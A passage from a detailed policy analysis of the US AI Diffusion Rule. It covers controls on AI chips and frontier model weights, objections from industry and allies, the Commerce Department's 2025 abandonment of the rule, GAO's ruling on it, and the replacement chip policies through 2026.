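BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions as evidence that diversion happens. Anthropic collected further cases, which vary in quality. In one, an operation sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023, for $12 million. That is about $226 a chip, whereas Heim put the price of a leading AI chip at more than $20,000, so these were clearly not leading AI chips. In a more relevant case, still unproven when Anthropic wrote, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with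 Nvidia chips, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Smugglers also move to countries without controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that after the United States imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. It expected new controls there to push smuggling on, perhaps to India or Latin America. This is the best argument for requiring a licence worldwide instead of adding countries one at a time.

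BIS then argued that the risk "is even greater" with weights because they are so easy to copy. It cited no case of diverted weights. The comparison with chips is also weaker than it looks, because chips are sold through distributors to many customers, so a shell company can order some. Nobody sells the weights of a leading closed model that way, and BIS noted that developers hold them closely. The record of chip smuggling shows that Chinese buyers badly want computing power and will break US law to get it, but the record of state hacking is better evidence of the danger to weights.

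BIS could reply that it expected US developers to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. If they did, the weights would sit in more places and their security would depend on more people. Writing the security rules after the copies had gone out would be too late.

### A number known in advance

Before a company ships anything, it has to know whether it needs a licence. Training compute is a good basis for a licensing rule because developers budget it in advance, and two engineers with the same records should calculate roughly the same figure.

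The alternative to a compute threshold is to control models that tests show to be dangerous. RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a "nascent field" in 2024, and test results depend on who is testing and how hard they try. A company that disliked a result could dispute the method, but it would have a harder time disputing a count of training operations, which is calculated by multiplication.

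A compute count may be hard to dispute, but outsiders would have had trouble checking it, because BIS would have relied on developers' own records, which few of them publish. The rule also still required some testing, since its exemption for closed models behind the best open one depended on benchmarks. And compute being convenient to count doesn't show that 10^26 was the right threshold. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, backed the rule's general approach but asked BIS to consider algorithmic progress and computing work other than pre-training. It also suggested defining controlled models differently in relation to open-weight ones.

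### Access in return for security

BIS thought foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. It was therefore willing to let chips and models go abroad if the recipients protected them.

Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a RAND paper published the day after BIS announced the rule, describes the strategy as using computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. Because the United States dominated AI chips, data centre operators that wanted large numbers of them had few alternatives, and it could ask for guards, vetted staff and limited ties to China in return. US officials had already been negotiating such deals privately, including one for data centres that Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, wanted to build in the Gulf. Heim saw an advantage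 in publishing the terms, so that others would know what they had to do.

A Brazilian company could gain access to more chips by meeting the security standards, but however good its security, it still faced a presumption of denial for model weights and could only use the models remotely. BIS defended the presumption as a way to make sure officials looked closely at every application.

The trade also depended on enforcement. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), speaking on the podcast with Heim, said that BIS was reportedly short of money and already struggling with its work. CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but urged officials to match any revision to what they could enforce. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended strict limits on imports by countries that failed to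 uphold US controls, including allies.

### What Anthropic supported

Anthropic was the rule's most prominent supporter among AI developers, and its closed models were the kind the weights control was meant to cover. In its submission of 29 April 2025, Anthropic said it "strongly supports" the rule and asked the Trump administration to keep the rule and its deadlines in place while making any revisions. It warned that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips and would use a delay to buy more.

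It recommended three changes:

- Countries facing chip caps should be able to get more chips if they had strong data centre security and signed agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling.
- BIS should lower the limit on what a company in those countries could buy without a licence, then roughly $40 million worth of chips.
- BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

All three are about chips or enforcement in general. The only mention of weights is a clause just before the list, in which Anthropic recommends "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It does not say which weights or restrictions it means, or discuss the 10^26 threshold or the security standards for storing weights abroad. Anthropic's public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), posted the next day, mentions weights only when describing what the rule covered.

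The submission therefore gives strong support to the chip rules and very little to ECCN 4E091. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the chip rules. It argued that a chip shortage was holding back American developers, presumably including itself, and that limits on data centres abroad would keep more of the construction in the United States.

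## Industry and allied objections

Chipmakers, cloud companies and their trade associations opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and the European Commission complained about it the day BIS announced it. They objected mainly to the caps on chips and to the country ranking used to set them. Few mentioned model weights, so most of the public argument over the rule had little to do with ECCN 4E091.

### Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft

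The rule limited how much of its main product Nvidia could export. In a statement Nvidia published on 13 January 2025, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Finkle argued that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, and so would restrict ordinary computing without making the United States any safer. He also thought American companies had built their lead by selling to the whole world, and that officials would squander it by deciding who could buy. He didn't mention model weights; the closest he came was complaining that the government wanted to control how "even software" is designed and marketed.

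Oracle, which rents out computing power, objected more loudly. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president there, wrote three long posts in seven weeks. The first, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), responded to a leaked draft. Glueck wanted the United States to fill the world's data centres with American chips before anyone else could supply them. He considered country quotas the worst idea in the draft, because they would work only if buyers had nowhere else to go. AI work can be split across many chips, so a buyer who can't get the best chips can use more of the weaker ones. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game, because AI chips descend from graphics chips.

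Glueck's second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), was mostly about cloud computing. Commercial data centres around the world use AI chips for jobs like detecting bank fraud, but he considered the number of chips involved far too small to worry about. Clusters that can train a frontier model use too much electricity to be hidden, and he thought BIS should have regulated those directly. He agreed that the United States must control both the use of AI abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction and the development abroad of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence.

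Trusted cloud companies could place at most 25 percent of their computing power in the capped countries, and at most 7 percent in any one. In *America Last* (2025), Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits reduced 143 countries to three and a half, leaving most of the world with no American chips by this route. The conclusion doesn't follow, because 7 percent was a maximum and a company could have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries.

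Microsoft wanted to keep much more of the rule. Its president, Brad Smith, praised the security requirements for trusted data centres in a post of 27 February 2025, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, and asked for more resources for the Commerce Department. But he wanted the administration to drop the caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. He wrote that customers in those countries had begun to doubt that they could buy enough computing capacity from Microsoft in future.

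Smith also said that Microsoft would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Spending and computing power are different measures, but these plans seem to have already met the rule's requirement that Microsoft keep half of its computing power in the country. The limits on what it could build in the capped countries were probably the bigger problem.

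### The trade associations

In December 2024, before BIS had published anything, five technology associations wrote to the White House. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), contains most of the arguments that others later repeated. The associations predicted that capped countries would buy from Chinese state-linked companies, and doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. They also pointed out that exporters would need their foreign competitors' sales figures to know how much of a country's cap remained.

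Industry groups objected to the procedure as much as to the substance. BIS had issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which could take effect before the public commented. According to the five associations, the government had also classed it as "not economically significant", although the threshold for significance was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that. In NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), six associations, including the National Association of Manufacturers, then asked President Biden to stop publishing last-minute rules. They complained that his administration was leaving any mistakes for its successor to fix.

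The procedural complaint is a good one. BIS gave companies 120 days before most of the rule applied and invited comments, but the comment period ended on the day compliance began. Comments on a draft tend to catch some of the drafting problems found in the weights control, such as its two notes numbered 2.

The most detailed objections came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue. In comments filed on 15 April, it went through the chip provisions one by one:

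- Every capped country had the same cap, whatever its size. India and Luxembourg could each receive the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. That is roughly one chip for every 28,000 Indians and one for every 13 Luxembourgers.
- Exporters would rush to apply early and ask for more than they needed, because whoever applied late might find the cap full. One large cloud company could use up a whole country's share.
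- Another BIS rule, published a day after this one, presumed that advanced wafers were for data centres. As the wafers moved between factories in several countries, the same computing power could count against caps repeatedly, and countries that merely package chips could exceed theirs.
- Packaging companies often couldn't calculate a wafer's TPP at all, because that other rule barred them from relying on specifications from designers that BIS hadn't approved.

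The objection that one company could fill a country's cap is weaker than it looks, because chips bought under trusted status didn't count towards the cap and the large cloud companies were the most likely to get that status. Their advantage gives some support to the association's other worry, that the system would favour a few giants over smaller American cloud providers. The objection about wafers is stronger, because a wafer passing through a packaging plant gives the country no computing power.

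TechNet (2025), another technology association, was milder. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 20 March, it asked for agreements between governments that would let friendly countries buy more. It also listed parts of the rule worth keeping, including licence exception AIA, the only exception that covered model weights.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further and urged Lutnick, in a 30 April letter from Rep. McCormick's office (2025), to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure.

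### Europe's divided single market

The European Commission responded on 13 January with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two said they were concerned about restrictions on chip exports to "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk, and that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's own interest. They did not threaten retaliation and said they looked forward to talking to the next administration.

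The list of favoured countries included 10 of the EU's 27 members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate, names the other 17: Portugal, Luxembourg, Austria, Greece, Malta, Cyprus and all 11 members in central and eastern Europe. Cyprus was worse off than the other 16 because it is in Country Group D:5, where BIS presumed denial of chip licences.

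Members of the Parliament complained that this split the single market, within which goods, services and capital are supposed to move between member states as freely as within one country. A German company could have gone on buying chips for a data centre in Frankfurt easily, while a Polish company in Warsaw would have competed for a share of Poland's cap. Opening a German subsidiary wouldn't have helped the Polish company, because BIS looked at where the ultimate parent was headquartered. Sending chips from Frankfurt to Warsaw would also have been a reexport under US law, although EU law recognises no border there.

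The European Parliament debated the rule on 11 February, with no resolution scheduled. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies in Europe, objected that the rule treated some EU members and NATO allies worse than others, and proposed a joint EU-US council on critical technology.

The weights control would have divided the single market too. A French developer could have copied a controlled model to its own servers in Warsaw under exception AIA, but would have needed a US licence to give a copy to a Polish bank. The Commission, the Parliament's briefing and DIGITALEUROPE discussed only chips. There was little reason to discuss weights, since no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations.

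Other governments' complaints came partly through American companies. Smith wrote that the rule left the leaders of partners like Poland asking why they were in the second tier. He had just been in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres, so his account of the Polish government's view comes from a company with a commercial interest in the country. Smith also wanted the status of Switzerland, Israel and India changed, describing them as friends of the United States.

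### The competitiveness argument

Almost all these objectors said that the rule would weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. Their argument has four premises:

1. Buyers who can't get American technology will turn to Chinese suppliers.
2. Lost sales will leave American companies with less money for research.
3. Licensing delays will hurt American companies more than their rivals.
4. Ranking allies will damage their trust in the United States as a supplier.

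The Commerce Department abandoned the rule before the main compliance deadline, so no cap limited any buyer and these predictions were never tested directly. Evidence for or against them has to come from what Chinese suppliers could sell and what American suppliers could lose.

### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

Smith and Glueck pointed to telecommunications, where Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, captured much of the world market with cheap equipment. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, similarly predicted that forcing countries to choose between the United States and China would alienate partners and strengthen China's position.

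In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic compared Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200. The Huawei chip performs 780 trillion operations a second and draws 750 watts, while the Nvidia chip performs 2,500 trillion and draws 1,200 watts. A buyer would therefore need a little over three Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and they would use about twice the electricity. Mario's Law still holds, but the buyer has to pay for the extra chips and electricity, which a Gulf state with cheap power might well do. Anthropic also conceded that Huawei's complete systems nominally matched or beat Nvidia's.

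Huawei's larger problem was making enough chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's previous chips came off the production line without defects, a figure that hadn't improved since 2020. Much of Huawei's supply came from abroad. IAPS cited reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced enough dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for a million Ascend 910Cs, despite US sanctions.

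A million of these chips would have a combined TPP of about 12.5 billion. The standard cap for one country over three years was 790 million. If Huawei had exported every chip, it could have matched the full American allowance for about 16 countries. Glueck counted 143 countries in the capped group.

To export chips, Huawei would also have had to turn away customers in China. Anthropic cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, a weaker model designed for the Chinese market, for $16 billion in early 2025. The Trump administration then restricted exports of the H20, which left those companies looking for a substitute. Huawei probably would not have sent many chips to Brazil or Poland while Chinese developers were so short of them.

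These figures come from supporters of the rule, and the defect rate is for an older chip. Even so, they make it unlikely that Huawei could have replaced American suppliers on a large scale in 2025 or soon after. The objectors have a better case over a longer period. Anthropic expected Chinese factories to improve, and guaranteed demand from more than a hundred countries would have helped pay for this. Chinese companies could also sell cloud services abroad without exporting many chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited Alibaba's overseas expansion and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt.

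The prediction is most convincing for models. An open-weight Chinese model such as DeepSeek's is free to download and runs on American chips, so its spread doesn't depend on Huawei's factories. Glueck made part of this point in February 2025, when he warned that customers who couldn't get American technology would build on DeepSeek. He meant customers who lacked American chips, but the argument applies equally to those who can't get American weights.

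### Sales, shortages and research money

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and that 17 percent of its revenue came from China. But the Chinese share is poor evidence against this rule, because separate controls already governed those sales and would have continued without it. Foreign revenue also included sales to the favoured countries, which faced few new restrictions. Only the remaining foreign revenue was at risk, and some of it would have survived under the caps or through trusted cloud companies.

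Glueck went much further and claimed that the rule shrank the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent. He must have counted nearly every sale outside the United States and the favoured countries as lost, and wrongly treated those countries as a small part of the market.

Defenders' stronger reply was that American developers couldn't get enough chips in 2025. As evidence of the shortage, Anthropic cited a public post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company needed many more. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a chip it can't sell in India to another customer, perhaps in Texas, and lose little or no revenue. The caps would have cut Nvidia's research budget only if the shortage had ended while they were in force.

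The rule was partly meant to move those sales to the United States. In July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep the incentives for building in the United States in whatever replaced the rule. Warren and Rounds (2025) treated the shift in sales as a benefit, whereas Smith had described it as a lost export opportunity.

### Who suffers from a licence requirement

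A licensing system delays companies even when they get the licence. Glueck thought the security requirements for trusted status would change the economics of building data centres abroad, and TechNet warned that new and untested procedures could disrupt expansion plans. Both objectors and supporters of the rule doubted that BIS could process applications quickly.

The claim that American companies would have suffered more than others is less obvious. The rule also covered nearly all advanced chips made abroad, so a European or Taiwanese chip designer would usually have needed the same licence as Nvidia. The rivals it did not cover were Chinese manufacturers working without American technology, so the claim depends on whether they had competing chips to sell.

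The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, made a similar complaint. Freifeld reported for Reuters in January 2025 that the council considered the limits on overseas sales arbitrary. The limits may have been arbitrary, but companies could read them in advance. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, Nolan (2026) reported that by July 2026, more than a year after the Commerce Department had abandoned the rule, Smith was complaining that Washington had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A company that has to plan a data centre years ahead may prefer a published rule, even a bad one, to relying on an official's unpublished judgement.

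### Ranking allies

To be on BIS's favoured list, a country had to have government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and companies that were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. BIS didn't show how each country scored on these criteria. Poland and Switzerland were on the list in the leaked draft but not in the rule published a few weeks later, and Glueck asked what they had done in the meantime. He also noted that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen.

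The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use its existing country groups, which identify low-risk allies. It complained that more than twenty NATO members were in the second tier. The actual number was 19 of the alliance's 32 members, still a majority.

The House China Select Committee (2025) called for a global response in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 2 January, because Chinese companies were accessing American chips through subsidiaries and cloud services outside China. This is a good reason to require licences in friendly countries, but it doesn't explain why the rule treated Portugal as a greater risk than Spain.

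Several supporters of tight controls also wanted to change how countries were ranked. Anthropic proposed letting countries with good security move up. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, suggested prioritizing countries by how they screened foreign investment, enforced export controls and protected research. Poland, which objected to its ranking, would then have known what to do to improve it.

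The Commission complained on the first day, which is direct evidence that the ranking annoyed allies. Their annoyance might not have changed what they bought, because they still needed chips and the alternatives in 2025 were poor. This premise is the best supported of the four, but it gives the least reason to expect a loss of market share.

### Objections to the weights control

Glueck made the most direct attack. In his December 2024 post he described the attempt to control models themselves as "the most absurd idea of all", and gave several reasons:

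- Adversaries can do plenty of harm without the most advanced models.
- They can train their own, using the huge amounts of data their surveillance produces.
- Researchers were finding ways to build advanced models with much less computing power and data.
- The draft exempted open models, so the government would control a model as dangerous and then lose interest once its developer published it.

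The last of these objections is the hardest to answer, because the rule required a licence for a closed model on guarded servers but not for the same model on a public website, where it is easier to misuse. BIS had a practical defence while no open model was above the threshold, since a company that relies on income from selling access to its best model is unlikely to publish it just to avoid applying for a licence. That defence would have failed once someone published a sufficiently large model, and BIS's answer was that it would then stop controlling closed models that were no better than the published one.

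Glueck's claim that adversaries can train their own models is weaker. DeepSeek showed a month later that a Chinese company could train a very good one. But DeepSeek's founder, whom Anthropic quoted, called the chip embargo the company's main constraint and thought Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. Stolen weights are worth most to developers who are short of computing power, which is why IAPS called weight theft a "compute shortcut".

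He also cited a RAND study to argue that current models gave little help to anyone planning a biological attack, and said that obtaining and handling the materials remained difficult. He was disputing the justification for the chip controls, which BIS also used for the controls on weights. His argument fairly described the models of 2024, but BIS was trying to regulate future models.

Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the 10^26-operation threshold itself. In a comment he posted online and said he had filed with BIS, he argued that more training compute doesn't automatically make a model dangerous, and that better algorithms would make the threshold a poor guide to ability. Developers were also starting to use more computing power when a model answers a question, to let it reason for longer, and a count of training operations excludes that. He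 wanted the government to regulate particular high-risk uses, as it does with AI in medical devices.

Someone who replied to the post made a good case for the threshold. If better methods let a developer train a model with fewer operations, developers in other countries can probably train one too, so there is less to gain from controlling it. BIS had reasoned similarly when it chose not to control models below 10^26 operations because foreign equivalents were already available. But the argument holds only if the better methods are public, since a developer that keeps them secret could have a model below the threshold that nobody abroad can reproduce.

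Kanan also feared for small companies and academic researchers. But he estimated that a developer would need more than 70,000 H100s for a month to reach the threshold, far more than any small company or university has. The danger to them was the provision on synthetic data, which he didn't mention. It could have brought a small model under the control if its developer trained it mostly on a large closed model's output.

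TechNet's objection was a single line in its list of recommendations: "Remove the regulatory distinction between open and closed source models." It didn't explain whether BIS should control both kinds or neither, but it presumably meant neither, since it asks for narrower controls in the rest of the letter. If BIS had controlled both, developers might have needed permission to publish large open models in the future. TechNet also criticises "arbitrary computing power thresholds" in the letter, but that passage is about how many chips a country could buy, not the 10^26 figure.

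In February 2025, Glueck also objected to the security requirements for trusted status under the chip rules. He noted that FedRAMP High requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction, and concluded that no data centre abroad could comply. BIS applied the same security paragraph to weights stored abroad under exception AIA. If Glueck was right, American companies couldn't have used the exception once the standards took effect, and would have needed a licence to keep a large closed model on their own servers in Ireland. However, BIS asked only for security *consistent with* FedRAMP High, which may have left room to drop the location requirement.

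Objections to the weights control were rare, judging roughly by the thirteen statements discussed here. These are Glueck's three posts, the statements of Nvidia and Microsoft, the two joint letters from trade associations, TechNet's letter, Kanan's comment, the statements of the Commission and DIGITALEUROPE, the Parliament's briefing, and the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), in which the Semiconductor Industry Association warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Twelve object to the chip rules or to how the government made the regulation. Three object to the treatment of models: Kanan's whole comment, a few paragraphs by Glueck and one line from TechNet.

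This section covers only selected prominent critics, so it can't show precisely what share of objections concerned weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 67 comments in docket BIS-2025-0001, and some less prominent ones may have said more about weights. Of six comments from the docket, by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Anthropic, IAPS, MIRI and Kanan, only Kanan's opposed controlling weights by training compute. The foundation wanted tighter controls on closed weights, IAPS wanted better security for models stored abroad, and Anthropic and MIRI broadly supported the rule.

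The companies' silence about the weight control doesn't mean they approved of it. Nvidia sells chips and has no frontier model to protect. In January 2025 the control covered no publicly known model, but the caps threatened sales that year. American developers expected to serve most foreign customers online, which the rule allowed, and exception AIA was supposed to let them store weights on their own servers in most countries. Microsoft had more reason than most to study the provision because it sells access to OpenAI's closed models through its cloud. Smith asked the government to keep the rule's security standards and "AI use restrictions" but didn't mention weights.

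The objections that dominated the debate are of little help in judging ECCN 4E091. A country that reaches its chip cap has less computing power than it wants and may look for another supplier. A bank in São Paulo that can't have a copy of an American model can still use it over the internet. It is worse off only if it needs to run the model on its own machines, perhaps because it can't send customers' data abroad, and then it can download an open Chinese model the same day.

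## How the rule was withdrawn and what now governs chips

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, but took another 18 months to remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations. Until then, ECCN 4E091 remained valid law, though officials had orders not to enforce it. During those months the department assembled a new set of chip controls piece by piece, but wrote no new general control on weights.

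### The May 2025 press release

In a press release on 13 May 2025, the department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". According to GAO, the department also called the rule's underlying policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

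Chipmakers, cloud companies and the European Commission had made these objections. The objection about second-tier status concerned the country ranking, which mattered far more for chips than for weights. The other two could also apply to weights, but the department didn't argue that controlling weights was a mistake in itself.

An agency has to publish a new rule to repeal a regulation, usually after proposing it and inviting comments, so a press release wasn't enough. The web version of the department's press release says that it "announced" a rescission, while the PDF says that it "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. In April 2026, almost a year after the announcement, the EAR still contained the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the requirement for weights and red flag 28.

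A promise not to enforce a rule protects companies less than a repeal does. Suppose a US developer had sent a Brazilian bank the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations during those months. The regulation required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The developer could be fairly confident that BIS would not act against it for exporting without one, but only while the department kept its non-enforcement policy. A new Commerce Secretary could have dropped that policy as quickly as the old one adopted it.

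The department had promised a replacement rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office, which reviews important regulations before agencies publish them. The department withdrew the draft in March. The title refers to the administration's general AI plan of July 2025, so it gives little indication of whether the draft covered model weights.

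### Was the announcement itself a rule?

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO this question on 19 November 2025. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. If the announcement was a rule, the department had to submit it.

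On 12 May 2026 GAO concluded that the department's instruction not to enforce met the legal definition of a rule, but the planned repeal did not. The instruction was complete, applied to every exporter, governed the department's future conduct and changed its policy. The department still had to write and publish the repeal, so Congress had nothing final to review.

Commerce had argued that nothing in the press release was final. It relied on a 2018 appeals court decision, under which an agency's action is final only if it ends the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that the court was deciding when a private party may sue, which has no bearing on when Congress may review a rule. It added that Commerce could not name any process in which the instruction was a preliminary step. There was no draft, proposal or request for comments.

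Commerce also argued that it had only told the public how it would use its own enforcement staff. The Act exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure if they don't substantially affect anyone else's rights or obligations. GAO had twice applied this exemption before, to the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting illegal border crossings and to the end of a programme that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO found that those cases were different because the underlying immigration law had continued to apply, whereas Commerce had in effect suspended the licensing requirements themselves. It compared the announcement to one in which a credit union regulator told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees.

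The distinction is less clear than GAO suggests. In a 2024 decision on student loans, GAO exempted a 12-month policy of not reporting borrowers who missed payments, partly because the payments remained due and interest kept accruing. The export regulation and its legal duty to get a licence also remained, but Commerce did not intend to enforce that duty again.

Commerce damaged its own case most by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". That statement is hard to reconcile with its argument, in the same letter, that the policy was an internal matter.

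The decision did not bring the AI Diffusion Rule back into use, because GAO advises Congress and cannot order the department to enforce a regulation. The formal repeal six months later made the question mostly moot.

### Chinese companies outside China

The announcement also cast doubt on a licence requirement that BIS had meant to keep. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The company's own location made no difference, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia was covered.

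In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into § 742.6 of the EAR and made it part of a new worldwide requirement. Four months later BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied.

BIS answered a year later, on 31 May, with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that companies still needed a licence for these sales. BIS also told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, which suggests that it expected some of them to hold chips sold in the meantime. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described a potential loophole that may have led companies to export advanced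 chips to Chinese entities abroad.

A short rule in May 2025 could have avoided this mess by repealing the new requirements and restoring the old one to its original place.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that took effect immediately. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the 2025 rule, including ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists deletions that include the foreign direct product rule for weights, the licence requirement for weights, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". For chips, BIS also removed the country caps, the data centre authorisations and licence exception AIA.

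Unpublished weights held in the United States are still subject to the EAR, because everything in the country is. But without their own entry, they presumably become EAR99, a classification that usually needs no licence. The US developer can now send its model to the Brazilian bank unless another restriction applies, such as an order like the one the department used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. If a French developer trains a model in Sweden on American-designed chips, that no longer brings the weights under US law.

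BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule. One is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move chips abroad for development, production and storage. The other is the worldwide reach that BIS had claimed over foreign-made advanced chips. Morrison Foerster calls keeping this reach a major development. The new rule's main purpose is to regulate what data centres around the world do with such chips, and BIS would have had trouble doing that without this reach.

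In the rule's summary and opening background, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and describes the repeal as formalising the May 2025 decision. Neither section gives a reason specific to weights. The accompanying press release doesn't mention the repeal or weights.

Yet BIS still warns of much the same dangers as in 2025, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. The rule calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with that one. Restricting chips addresses only part of BIS's earlier concern about stolen models, because it does not prevent the theft of the weights.

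### Guidance on Huawei, diversion and military training

BIS began the replacement chip policy on the day the department stopped enforcing the old one, by issuing three guidance documents. It used them to warn companies how existing regulations might apply, without adding new ones.

The most aggressive of these dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licences. A general prohibition in the EAR bars anyone from knowingly buying, using or servicing an item involved in a violation, so a company using these chips could face penalties even outside the United States. The department announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks.

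Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule had predicted that countries short of American chips would turn to Huawei. The department tried to make Huawei's chips legally risky for anyone to use, while also making American chips easier to buy. Huawei couldn't have supplied many chips to foreign buyers in 2025 anyway, so it is hard to tell how much effect the threat had.

Another document listed warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and checks a seller should make, such as whether a data centre has the power and cooling to run the chips ordered. The remaining document warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or computing services if they knew that a customer would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

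The guidance on training overlapped with red flag 28, but it was based on the model's purpose, while red flag 28 was based on whether the model would take 10^26 operations to train. Purpose is closer to what the government cares about, and a compute threshold would miss a small model built to guide missiles. However, a cloud provider can count the chips a customer rents but often can't tell what the customer is doing with them. A Chinese developer of a general-purpose chatbot may also have no military purpose in mind until the military asks to use it.

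### Deals and the export programme

The administration negotiated large chip sales directly with friendly governments and their companies. President Trump visited the Gulf in the week of the May 2025 announcement. The United States and the United Arab Emirates also announced plans for a large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

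If each GB300 counts for about 40,000 TPP, as the speed of the earlier GB200 implies, one of these authorisations covered about 1.4 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a whole country was 790 million over three years. That rule also allowed some exports beyond the cap, so the comparison overstates the change, but it gives an idea of the scale of sales the department was willing to approve.

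The department still asked for security measures in exchange for chips, but officials now settled the terms case by case. Brazilian or Polish officials can't learn much from an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, particularly if it depends on investments or diplomatic favours that their own governments can't match.

The administration also began to promote exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, security measures, applications and AI models for foreign buyers. The government can help to finance these packages. In January 2025 the same department had been preparing to apply a presumption of denial to requests from companies from most countries for the weights of leading closed models. The two policies don't strictly conflict, because a package can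 offer a model through an interface without handing over its weights, and any package still has to comply with export controls. But the new programme gave the department little reason to revive the weights control.

### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 the department loosened the controls on China itself. Until then BIS had reviewed applications to send advanced chips there with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, naming Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer generation is above the limit, with a TPP of around 40,000.

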